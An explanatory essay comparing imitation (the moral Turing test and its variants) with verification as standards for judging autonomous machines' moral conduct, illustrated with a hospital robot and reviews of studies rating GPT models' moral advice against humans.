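# Verification versus Imitation as Standards for the Moral Performance of Autonomous Machines

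## The question and the terms it needs

Verification and imitation are two standards for judging the moral performance of autonomous machines, that is, how well their conduct meets moral norms. An autonomous machine acts without an operator directing each step. Hospital robots, driverless cars and programs that answer a company's email are all autonomous to some degree. Under the imitation standard, a machine does well if its moral answers or actions pass for, or compare well with, a human's. Under the verification standard, it does well if a transparent, accountable process of reasoning reliably predicts its conduct. Arnold and Scheutz (2016) contrasted the two standards in *Against the moral Turing test* and favored verification.

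Suppose a hospital robot is escorting a patient in pain to a treatment room when it comes upon an injured child, alone, with no nurse in sight. Carrying on would leave the child without help, while stopping would prolong the patient's pain. The robot could call for help and stay with both of them, provided somebody is free to come. Nobody programmed it for this exact situation, and the ward has to decide beforehand whether to let it work in the corridor by itself. What would justify trusting it to do so?

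One answer is that it acts as a good nurse would. The ward could put the robot and human nurses through the same staged emergencies, write up what each did, and give the accounts to experienced staff without saying which are the robot's. If the staff cannot pick out the robot's accounts, or think them no worse than the rest, the ward accepts the robot. The other answer is that people can inspect how it makes decisions and correctly predict its behavior from what they find. An engineer lays out the rules that govern the robot (for example, a bleeding wound takes priority over pain, and no patient is left without a call to staff), works out from them how it will behave when it meets the child, and checks that it behaves that way.

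A robot can do well on one of these counts and badly on the other. A robot that learned from thousands of hours of recordings of nurses at work might behave impeccably in every staged emergency, though no one could explain what in the scene it was responding to. A robot with four published rules, the first of which is to finish every escort, might roll past the child, as anyone who had read the rules would have predicted.

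### Turing's game

The first answer descends from a proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a party game. To answer the original question, he would have had to define "machine" and "think", and if common usage determines what those words mean, the way to find out is an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who asks them questions to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The machine only has to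 do as well as the man did, and its success depends on whom the interrogator believes, whether or not the answers are true.

If the questions are about right and wrong, the game becomes a moral Turing test, which a machine passes when judges cannot tell it from a human at better than chance.

### Testing and verifying

Software engineers face a similar choice whenever they ask whether a program is fit to use. They can test it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing what comes out with what should come out. Or they can verify it: examine the program itself, or an exact model of it, and show that it has some property whatever the input. (Many engineers use "verification" more loosely and count testing as one kind of it. The narrower sense is the useful one here.)

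The difference comes largely from the number of possible situations. Suppose the robot's response in the corridor could depend on thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the child is bleeding, whether the patient can stand and whether a nurse is within earshot. These facts can combine in 2^30 ways, a little over a billion, and a hospital that staged one combination a minute, nonstop, would need about two thousand years to test them all. Testers therefore use a sample. If the robot makes no errors in a thousand cases picked at random from the situations it will really meet, a statistical rule of thumb puts its failure rate below about three in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. That result is valuable, but it doesn't show where the remaining failures lie, and it no longer applies if the robot moves to a different kind of ward.

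Verification starts from the program instead. Suppose the engineer finds that the code for stopping reads only three of the thirty facts: whether there is a child, whether the child is hurt, and whether any staff are present. The other twenty-seven cannot change the result, so she has only eight combinations to check instead of a billion, and she can check them by hand. If the code makes the robot stop and call for help in the one combination with a hurt child and no staff, she has shown that it will do so every time, provided the robot's sensors report the three facts correctly. If the camera misidentifies a hurt child as a bag of laundry, the robot may fail to stop even though the code is correct.

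Formal verification is the mathematical version of her exercise. It proves that a model of the system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers separately check whether the specification is right, which they call validation. The robot that rolls past the child because of its first rule may still meet its specification perfectly.

The imitation standard is a form of testing that judges a machine's outputs, with people as the measure of a good output. The verification standard takes its name and its ambition from formal verification in engineering, but Arnold and Scheutz mean something broader than mathematical proof. They want builders to make a system transparent by designing it to represent explicitly how it makes decisions from norms.

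All this assumes that there is something to inspect. A system is a black box to an observer who can see its outputs but not how it reaches them. Sometimes this depends only on who the observer is. If the manufacturer keeps the robot's code secret, the robot may be a black box to the ward but fully understandable to the manufacturer. Large neural networks are harder to inspect. The developers of a language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives) have every number that makes up the model, but they still cannot simply read off why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to trace the causes inside such networks. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), they can identify causal links between internal representations in smaller models, but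 not well enough to confirm that a moral verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

Turing deliberately made his players black boxes. He put them in another room and had them type so that the interrogator could judge them only by their answers.

### Performance, agency and competence

If the robot rolls past the child, people might complain that it did the wrong thing, and also that it is to blame. The first complaint is about moral performance, and it makes sense whatever sort of thing the robot is. The second assumes that the robot has moral agency, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* separates moral agency from agency in general and ties moral agency to accountability. Dogs are agents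 on that account, but few people would hold a dog morally accountable for anything.

Machines that fall short of moral agency can still differ in how morality enters their workings. The philosopher James Moor sorted them into grades. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time merely has good effects. A cockpit alarm that sounds when an aircraft flies too near the ground ranks higher, because its designers built a concern for safety into it. At the next grade, what Moor called an explicit ethical agent identifies morally relevant information and uses it to reach a decision, much as a chess program uses the position on the board to choose a move. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and humans are the only uncontroversial examples. Moor recommended explicit ethical agents as the realistic target for builders. A hospital robot that weighs the child's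 injury against the patient's pain would be one.

Both standards are meant to measure moral performance, not to establish moral agency. Nurses who cannot tell the robot's conduct from a colleague's have learned something about its conduct, but not whether it could deserve blame. An engineer who has traced every rule in the robot has not learned that either. Philosophers disagree about whether moral agency requires consciousness, for instance, but a ward can apply either standard without settling that question.

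The vocabulary makes this easy to forget. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser presented the moral Turing test as a test for an "artificial moral agent" and suggested that a machine that passed would count as morally intelligent on some definitions. The caution in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* applies here: people's ratings of a model's moral outputs do not show that the model has moral agency or moral understanding.

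One can say what a machine ought to do while leaving the blame with people, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar do in their 2026 survey, *Beyond Verdicts*. They make no claim about the moral status of language models. When they write that a model ought to do something, they mean that its failure to do it could justify guilt or blame on the part of the user or the developer.

Recent work on language models adds a third notion, moral competence, which falls between the other two. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines moral performance as producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The worry behind the distinction is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath, which Haas and colleagues (2026) call the facsimile problem.

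Competence, which depends on whether the reasons are good, is close to what the verification standard requires but not identical to it. Verification depends on whether people can see the process of reasoning and whether it predicts the conduct, and a process might meet both conditions while relying on poor reasons. "Competence" also has a much more demanding sense, in which only a being capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others is morally competent. In that sense, the word means roughly the same as "agency", and current language models have no moral competence.

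### From the moral Turing test to software agents

Allen, Varner and Zinser wrote the article *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. Allen, a philosopher of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, took his plan for the article to Varner, an ethicist. Allen began with the technical question of whether a machine could compute what a moral theory such as Kant's or Bentham's requires. The moral Turing test was one of several ideas in the paper, and people continued to discuss it apart from the rest.

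Sixteen years later, Arnold and Scheutz granted that earlier writers had introduced the idea carefully and with caveats, but objected that people who wanted to build moral reasoning into machines still used it as a touchstone. They cited *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, which Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm published in 2015. Nobody had yet worked the test out in detail, but it still influenced what people thought they should demand of autonomous systems. Arnold and Scheutz proposed that they demand verification instead. The dispute continues. Bohn has defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further reply in 2025.

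Arnold and Scheutz had mainly social robots in mind. Language models have since made the choice between the standards more pressing, partly because they are the harder kind of black box and partly because they have begun to act. When a chatbot answers a question about the child in the corridor, a nurse can read the answer and ignore it. Once developers connect the same model to software tools, its output can send a message, run a program or change a medical record without a nurse reading it first.

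Snoswell and colleagues describe such systems as operating in place of the user. Developers could in principle constrain one tightly enough to foresee every ethical consideration it might meet and resolve every conflict in advance. Otherwise, Snoswell and colleagues argue, it will have to do its ethical reasoning on the spot, as the robot does in the corridor. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) gives a high-stakes example, a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants, in its account of a *Nature* paper by its researcher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities. May and co-authors argue that proof of moral competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". They expect a good record of outputs to be weaker evidence than an account of what produces them.

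Most evaluation has gone the other way. Snoswell and colleagues found 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and counted what each one did:

| What the evaluation did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Scored the model's verdicts | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model for a justification | 33 |
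| Let the model act in an interactive scenario | 2 |
| Gave the model raw information and left it to find what mattered morally | 1 |

The last row is directly relevant to the hospital example. In nearly all of these studies, someone has already picked out what the system should consider, whereas the robot has to notice the injured child among the trolleys and visitors. Snoswell and colleagues finished their search in July 2025, when the number of such papers was doubling about every fourteen months, so the proportions may have changed since. *Position* (August 2026) repeats their finding that evaluations of justifications tend to check surface features, such as consistency, rather than whether the reasoning supports the final decision. It relies on their survey for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

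*MoReBench* (2025) is one attempt to score the reasoning process. It uses the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. The benchmark consists of 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that experts consider essential to include or avoid. A model can reach any of several defensible conclusions and still score well. Results on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well models reasoned about these scenarios.

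According to Snoswell and colleagues, a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. They think current models understand morality much better than they act on it. If they are right, ward staff could question their robot about ethics, get excellent answers, and still not know what it will do when it finds the child.

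## Imitation as a standard: the moral Turing test and its variants

In the original moral Turing test (MTT), people question a robot about ethics and judge whether its answers sound human. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed this test but were dissatisfied with it, and in the same passage they described two versions based on actions.

Other writers have proposed related tests. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had already argued for a total Turing test, which covers everything a machine does as well as what it says. It has an obvious moral application. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, propose an ethical Turing test that compares a machine's choices with those of ethicists. *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) treats the moral Turing test as a goal for designers.

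| Version | Who judges | What they see | When the machine passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational MTT | Human interrogators | Answers about morality from a hidden machine and a hidden human | The interrogators cannot identify the machine at better than chance |
| MTT with described actions | A human interrogator | Pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by the machine, without identifying details | The interrogator cannot identify the machine at better than chance |
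| Comparative MTT (cMTT) | A human interrogator | The same pairs of descriptions | The interrogator does not report the machine as less moral than the human |
| Total Turing test, applied to morals | People who live or work with the machine | All that it says and does, for as long as they like | They cannot tell its conduct from a human's |
| Ethical Turing test | Ethicists, who answer the same dilemmas as the machine | A set of dilemmas with a choice of actions | A significant number of its choices match theirs |
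| cMTT as a design goal (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm) | Left open | Conduct across a set of ethically relevant situations | The machine is unfailingly more moral than the human |

### Conversation

Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed the conversational test as a way to "bypass disagreements about ethical standards". The hospital's ethics committee might include a utilitarian, who wants the robot to do whatever leaves the least suffering, and a Kantian, who thinks it may not break its commitment to the patient it is escorting. They may never agree on the right answer to a question about the injured child. Both can still serve as interrogators, because the test compares the machine with a human player instead of with agreed answers, and they only have to decide which player is the machine.

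Allen, Varner and Zinser saw a weakness in how much weight the moral Turing test puts on the ability to articulate moral judgments. A Kantian might accept that emphasis, since Kant required a good agent to reach its actions by reasoning in a certain way. But Mill allowed that an action could be right whatever the agent's motives, and most people have seen a small child do something kind that the child could not have explained. In *Sponsor a "morality turing test" contest*, a forum thread that quotes their proposal, commenters added that a psychopath might have no trouble talking well about morality. They also thought that a machine might fail simply by saying something controversial, such as by professing atheism to religious judges.

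### Described actions

In the second version nobody talks to the machine. The interrogator works from written accounts, like the staff who read about the staged emergencies.

Allen, Varner and Zinser rejected this version soon after stating it, concluding that distinguishability was the wrong criterion. Suppose busy nurses sometimes forget to tell the patient why they have stopped, but the robot never forgets. An interrogator who notices this can identify the robot every time, so the robot fails the test because it behaved better than the nurses.

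The cMTT therefore keeps the pairs of descriptions but has the interrogator judge whether one agent acted less morally than the other. It no longer matters if the interrogator recognizes the robot. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that researchers claimed a cMTT pass for a language model even though the same participants often recognized its text as a machine's.

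This repair partly defeats the purpose of the conversational test, because committee members have to apply their own ethical standards to say who acted less morally. If the robot leaves its patient to help the child and the nurse stays with hers, the utilitarian may rate the robot higher and the Kantian lower, so the result depends on who sits on the committee.

How much this matters depends on the cases. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about his later work, Allen points out that philosophers focus on hard cases because those test their theories. He finds a surprising amount of agreement in practical ethics. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. A panel drawn from all four groups would probably agree about most of what a hospital robot does in a day, but could easily disagree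 about the emergency that the hospital was worried about in the first place.

### Working alongside the machine, or examining it

Harnad thought typed conversation was too small a sample of what people can do. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he argued that a candidate should be able to do everything a real person can do in the world of objects and people, and that people should be unable to distinguish its behavior from a real person's. He meant this as a test for having a mind. As a moral test, it would put the robot on the ward, where nurses and patients would judge it by what they see it do from day to day.

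One advantage is that nobody writes the situation up beforehand, so the robot has to notice the child for itself. But emergencies are rare, so the judges might wait months for one, and if the robot then rolls past, a real child goes without its help. The judges would also recognize a robot that acts better than the nurses, as they would in the version with described actions.

The Andersons' ethical Turing test is much less like Turing's game, because nobody has to guess who is who. It works like an exam marked against the ethicists' answers. The Andersons used it to test GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from examples. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that each example consists of two actions, one more ethical than the other. Whole numbers record how far each action involves features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy,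 with a positive number if the feature is present and a negative one if it is absent. The program uses a collection of these pairs to derive a rule for preferring one action to another.

In 2014 the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the program's choice in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, and some of the questions came from cases that the program had learned from, so the figure probably overstates the program's performance. The figure, like any "significant number" of matches, is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the ethicists agreed with one another. If two ethicists typically agree on 88 per cent of such questions, the program is about as close to them as they are to each other, but if they typically agree on 99 per cent, it is an outlier.

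### A goal for designers

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm asked what an engineer would have to build for a robot to pass, but did not put a machine in front of judges. They reasoned that people decide whether someone is generous by watching how that person behaves, and that performance is likewise all anyone can observe in a robot. They also thought that merely matching humans would be too low a standard, since people want robots to be more reliable than they are themselves. They therefore set the demanding pass mark in the last row of the table, which they saw as a tool for assessing risk during design.

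Their proposed robot reasons with a logic of time and obligation, adapted from the philosopher Arthur Prior, that represents the future as a tree. In the corridor, one branch begins with the robot stopping for the child and another with it carrying on, and each divides again according to what other people do, such as whether a nurse answers the call. A complete path through the tree is a "chronicle", and the robot needs a procedure for evaluating chronicles. Prior did not want to define obligation as whatever has the best total consequences, because he thought the notion of total consequences made no sense when the future depends partly on the choices of other free agents.

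The logic has operators for "it will be the case, x units of time from now, that" (F(x)), "it is possible that" (M) and "it is obligatory that" (O). A designer then chooses principles that connect them. One candidate is the Kantian principle that whatever is obligatory is possible:

O F(x)p → M F(x)p

If p stands for "the robot is beside the child and also in the treatment room", and no branch of the tree contains that state five minutes from now, the robot has no obligation to bring it about then. Another candidate, which they call the Hintikka principle, forbids whatever is impossible: ¬M F(x)p → O ¬F(x)p. They leave open exactly which principles of this kind to accept.

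Prior believed that anyone with a complete description of the situation and of the relevant moral rules could automatically infer their true obligation. Nobody can have such a description, so Gerdes and Øhrstrøm settle for a robot that works in a restricted domain. They expect that someone will always be able to find a case outside that domain in which the robot fails.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take their example from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save only one of two people from drowning. It rescues a detective instead of a twelve-year-old girl because it calculates that he is more likely to survive. The detective is sure that a human would have tried to save the girl. A judge who agrees with him about humans could identify the robot from its choice, so the robot would fail the version of the test that uses described actions. In a cMTT, the result would depend on whether the judge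 thought the calculation was right. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm partly side with the detective, concluding that any formal system of ethics will have some unacceptable consequences and need revision. They do not think this disqualifies the robot, since humans also have to revise their moral reasoning. But they warn that a system able to pass the test might still make unsatisfactory decisions in practice.

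An engineer could read the rules of such a robot and work out what it would do, so their design partly meets the verification standard too. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes to reach the same goal by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Its example is an agent in a simple grid world that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Such an agent may contain no rule about fairness that an engineer could read. If the two systems acted alike, the judges in an MTT could not tell which one had rules.

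### "No better than chance"

The first two versions use the same pass mark, and it is an unstable one. Suppose that judges take part in 100 trials. In each they see one machine and one human, and they identify the machine correctly 58 times. Judges who were only guessing would do at least that well with probability

P(X ≥ 58) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed from k = 58 to k = 100, ≈ 0.07.

By convention, a result counts as better than chance only if guessing would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, so the machine passes. If the hospital instead runs 1,000 trials and the judges are right in 580, the probability of getting that result by guessing is less than one in a million, and the machine fails. Yet the judges were right 58 per cent of the time in both cases.

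A moral Turing test is unreliable if it treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none, because small tests often miss real differences. If the judges' true accuracy is 58 per cent, the machine has roughly an even chance of passing with 100 trials and almost none with 1,000. A manufacturer could therefore improve its machine's chance of passing by keeping the test short.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before any trials take place, the hospital decides how detectable a machine may be and still count as indistinguishable for its purposes. Say that it chooses 60 per cent. It then presumes that the judges' true accuracy is 60 per cent or higher, and passes the machine only if the results would be improbable on that presumption. With 58 correct out of 100, the relevant probability is that of 58 or fewer correct answers from judges whose true accuracy is 60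 per cent. That is about 0.38, far too high to rule the presumption out, so the machine does not pass. Here is how the two rules treat several results:

| Judges' score | Share correct | Passes under "no better than chance"? | Passes an equivalence test with a 60% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | Yes (p = 0.06) | No (p = 0.87) |
| 58 of 100 | 58% | Yes (p = 0.07) | No (p = 0.38) |
| 580 of 1,000 | 58% | No (p < 0.000001) | No (p = 0.10) |
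| 5,100 of 10,000 | 51% | No (p = 0.02) | Yes (p < 0.000001) |

The "no better than chance" rule passes a machine that judges identified 70 per cent of the time and fails one that they identified 51 per cent of the time. The equivalence test fails the first machine and passes the second. A machine that judges identify 58 per cent of the time can also pass the equivalence test, but the hospital would need about 1,700 trials to establish that the true rate is below 60 per cent, so a short test puts the manufacturer at a disadvantage.

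The hospital should also set a lower limit, say 40 per cent. Judges who are right only 30 per cent of the time can tell the machine from the human quite well but mistake each for the other. Allen, Varner and Zinser's wording, which only covers accuracy above chance, would let that machine pass.

The hospital must still decide whether 60 per cent is the right limit, which statistics cannot settle. It must also check for a minority of judges who are never fooled, because an average can conceal them. If 84 judges out of 100 guess and the other 16 recognize the robot every time, the expected score is 42 plus 16, which is again 58. In that case something gives the robot away, and the other judges may soon learn to spot it. The calculations above also assume independent trials, so ten judges with ten trials each provide weaker evidence than a hundred judges with one trial each.

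The cMTT has the same main problem if a pass means only that the judges found no significant difference in morality. With ten judges who have only weak opinions, almost any machine would pass. A similar remedy is for the hospital to decide in advance how much worse than the nurses the robot may be, and to pass it only if the evidence rules out anything worse.

### Averages and single cases

Suppose the judges in a cMTT rate conduct in 100 emergencies, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The nurses get 70 in every case. The robot gets 74 in 95 of them because it is a little more patient and thorough. In the other five it leaves an injured child on the floor and gets 0. Its average is 95 × 74 / 100 = 70.3, so it beats the nurses and passes. If the judges counted wins instead, it would win by 95 cases to 5.

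Allen, Varner and Zinser anticipated this, noting that a machine might act immorally, and worse than the human did, without losing the overall comparison. They suggested tightening the test so that the machine must not come out worse in any single comparison. The robot in the example would fail this stricter test in five comparisons.

Taken literally, though, the tightened rule would also exclude nearly every nurse. Two good nurses compared over 100 emergencies will each do worse in some of them, so each would fail against the other. Judges also make mistakes. Suppose a machine is as good as the human in every case, but the panel has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly marking it lower in each one. Its chance of getting through 100 cases without a bad mark is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and this falls further as more cases are added.

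Under a more usable rule, several judges would rate each case. The robot could score a few points below the nurse in some cases, but it would fail the test if most of the judges called any one of its actions seriously wrong. This rule would catch the abandonment of the five children without penalizing the robot for noise in the ratings. It would still miss any failure that doesn't occur in the listed cases. If the robot does something appalling in one emergency out of every thousand, a random list of 100 emergencies will miss it about nine times out of ten.

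Allen, Varner and Zinser thought even the tightened test might set too low a standard, because humans often behave badly and a designer might reasonably aim for a machine that behaves better. They also expected people to be less tolerant of a machine whose calculated decision harmed someone than of a person who did the same.

Wallach and Allen knew of all these weaknesses, but in their 2009 book, *Moral Machines*, they still thought the cMTT might be the only workable standard. Their earlier article with Smit, *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), helps to explain why. It observed that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, such as winning chess games or vacuuming floors, but that moral behavior has no clear task specification. The article left open, for example, whether a robot should rush to a stranger's aid if that delays its work for its owner.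 It also listed the criteria for success in building an artificial moral agent among the field's unanswered questions. Allen and colleagues wanted machines to act as if they were moral agents, whether or not they really were. Without an agreed specification, engineers can at least measure a machine's behavior against human conduct.

Verification has a problem here, since an engineer cannot prove that a robot meets a specification that nobody has written. The problem is less serious where the machine's surroundings are simple. In what Allen calls relatively closed environments, designers may be able to decide the morally preferred action for each situation beforehand and use that list as the specification. A hospital robot that meets strangers in corridors works in a more open environment.

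## Passing for human, being preferred and being right

A nurse gives a patient a double dose of a mild painkiller by mistake. The patient is not harmed, and the nurse asks a chatbot whether she has to tell the patient. Suppose she does have to, because patients have a right to know what has happened to them.

The chatbot might reply, "honestly i'd leave it, you'll only worry her." Judges who see this next to a reply from another nurse can't tell which is the machine's, but they prefer the human's, and the chatbot's advice is wrong. The chatbot might instead write three sympathetic paragraphs, weighing the patient's autonomy against her peace of mind and concluding that silence is kinder. Every judge identifies the machine and most prefer its answer, but the advice is wrong. Or it might write, "Disclose. Absence of harm does not cancel the patient's right to the information." The judges again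 identify the machine and prefer the human's reply, but the machine's advice is right.

A machine can pass for human, win the judges' preference or give the right answer without doing either of the other two. The original moral Turing test measures whether a machine passes for human, and the comparative version (cMTT) measures something close to preference, but neither measures whether the machine is right. News reports often treat the three as the same. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, for example, describes a study that asked people which of two passages they thought was better.

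### GPT-4 against undergraduates

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) was the first large moral Turing test of a language model. US adults read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as shooting a dog or robbing a passerby at gunpoint. The other five, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, only broke a convention.

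In each pair, a student had written one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4 the other. The human passages came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. Two raters picked the best student answer to each question, partly by how much they agreed with it. For GPT-4, the researchers kept the first answer. Its answers were much longer at first, so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters, which brought the average down to 405, against 324 for the students. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases like "In my opinion", which GPT-4 had used to begin almost every answer.

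The student wrote that the robber's intentions were wrong from the beginning and that he had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and about a cycle of addiction and harm. Both condemned the robbery, so a judge who preferred one passage preferred its explanation or its writing rather than its verdict.

The abstract reports a sample of 299, the number of people who completed the survey, but the results come from 286 because 13 failed an attention or comprehension check. These judges first answered ten questions about each pair of passages, such as which responder was more virtuous, and could always choose "no preference". Nobody had told them that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

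| What the judges compared | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.0 |
| Rationality | 2.4 |
| Agreement with the answer | 2.1 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.5 |
| Virtue | 1.2 |
| Fairness | 1.1 |
| Being a better person | 1.1 |
| Compassion, emotion, bias | No significant difference |

A judge who agreed more with GPT-4 in five pairs, with the student in three and with neither in two would give GPT-4 a lead of 2. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect (r = 0.64), but this statistic reflects how consistently the judges favoured GPT-4 as well as by how much, and most favoured it by a modest amount.

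Aharoni and colleagues count this result as passing the cMTT. It meets the rule that judges must not rate the machine as less moral, but Allen, Varner and Zinser meant the judges to compare the human's actions with the machine's. Here GPT-4 only commented on the actions of robbers and funeral guests.

The researchers then told the judges that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and asked them to go through the pairs again and identify it. The judges were right about 71 per cent of the time, averaged over the ten pairs (r = 0.74), although the researchers had predicted that they would do no better than chance. The rate ranged from 58 per cent for the passages about setting a fire to 82 per cent for those about trying on a shirt in a store. Four judges in five were right more than half the time, a figure easily misread as the share of correct answers.

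GPT-4 did well on preference but failed to pass for human. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the judges may have recognized it because its answers seemed better, but their data give this idea little support. The judges preferred GPT-4 by a wider margin on moral transgressions than on breaches of convention, so if quality had been the clue, they should have recognized it more often on the moral ones. They did so slightly less often, in about 70 per cent of cases against 73. With only five pairs of each kind, this is not strong evidence against the idea either. When asked how the passages differed, 70 per cent of the judges selected word choice, 70 per cent selected length and 48 per cent selected how rational the explanation was. However, they gave these reasons after learning that a computer had written some of the passages, and people are not always good at knowing how they recognized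 something.

GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. The researchers used its default settings and did not ask it to sound like a person. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a current model, told to write like a philosophy student, would be recognized as a machine. The judges' cultural background also limits the result. One of the breaches of convention was eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, which is good manners in much of the world, and judges there might see no merit in either explanation of why it is wrong.

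### GPT-4 and GPT-4o against a professional

Undergraduates are a fairly easy comparison, even when raters have picked out the best of them. Danica Dillion and colleagues chose a harder one, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Their work appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Nine hundred people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 50 dilemmas. According to Scientific American, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder reports that they saw no significant difference in nuance. In a companion study, people also rated a GPT model's moral explanations above those of ordinary participants, though by small margins. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) likewise describes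 GPT-4o's advantage as slight.

"Correct" in that list is a rating like the others. People thought GPT-4o's advice was more correct than Appiah's, so the rating measures preference rather than whether the advice was right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

GPT-4o might also have seen some of the answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that the model's training data overlap in time with at least some of the columns. For their own comparison, they used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after that model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that the two sets of advice would be similar in style.

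In a pilot in 2023, three groups of judges read both replies without knowing who had written them and chose the more useful. An earlier report on the pilot, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), gives the counts:

| Judges | Choices in favor of GPT-4 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 311 of 517 | 60% |
| MBA students | 135 of 263 | 51% |
| Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics | 61 of 110 | 55% |

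Only the online group's preference was statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts found the model's advice as valuable as Appiah's, but the expert figure comes from 11 people, too few to establish parity. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.51 to 3.00, is compatible with experts choosing GPT-4 anywhere from a third to three quarters of the time.

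Their preregistered main experiment recruited 642 participants online. Those who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7 per cent of the time, down from 60 per cent in the pilot. They also rated its advice 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4's large advantage over undergraduates was therefore mostly absent against a professional whose style it was copying. It is still striking that ordinary readers saw no clear difference in quality between advice from a 2023 chatbot and advice from a well-known moral philosopher.

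People may also be unable to tell whether a human or a machine wrote a piece of moral advice. Meincke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Piers Howe and others, in which people preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice to that of professional columnists, including Appiah, and could not tell which was which. Aharoni's judges could identify GPT-4, and Meincke and colleagues suggest this may be because nobody had instructed it to write like a human expert. If so, a machine's chance of passing for human depends heavily on a sentence or two in its instructions.

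### Style and length

In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's passages were more formal than the students' and a quarter longer. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues had conceded that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. They proposed that future studies match the length more closely or replace the text with illustrations.

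Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tried altering the style. They used two models from the GPT-3.5 family, which is older than GPT-4. The models and 30 people answered 60 questions, each with a yes or no and a short justification. Some questions had no moral content. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. New participants then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, earning a small payment for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the answer.

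Participants identified the source 64 per cent of the time for the older model, davinci-002, and 71 per cent for the newer one, davinci-003, so the newer model was, if anything, easier to spot. Both models tended to repeat the wording of the question, which often asked whether something was "appropriate", and participants learned to associate that word with AI. They also suspected a machine when an answer was longer, had no typos or did not use "I".

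Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the answers from davinci-002 to imitate human examples, making them shorter and adding typos. Another 77 people judged the results. Detection fell for every kind of question, dropping below 60 per cent for the personal dilemmas, though it stayed above chance.

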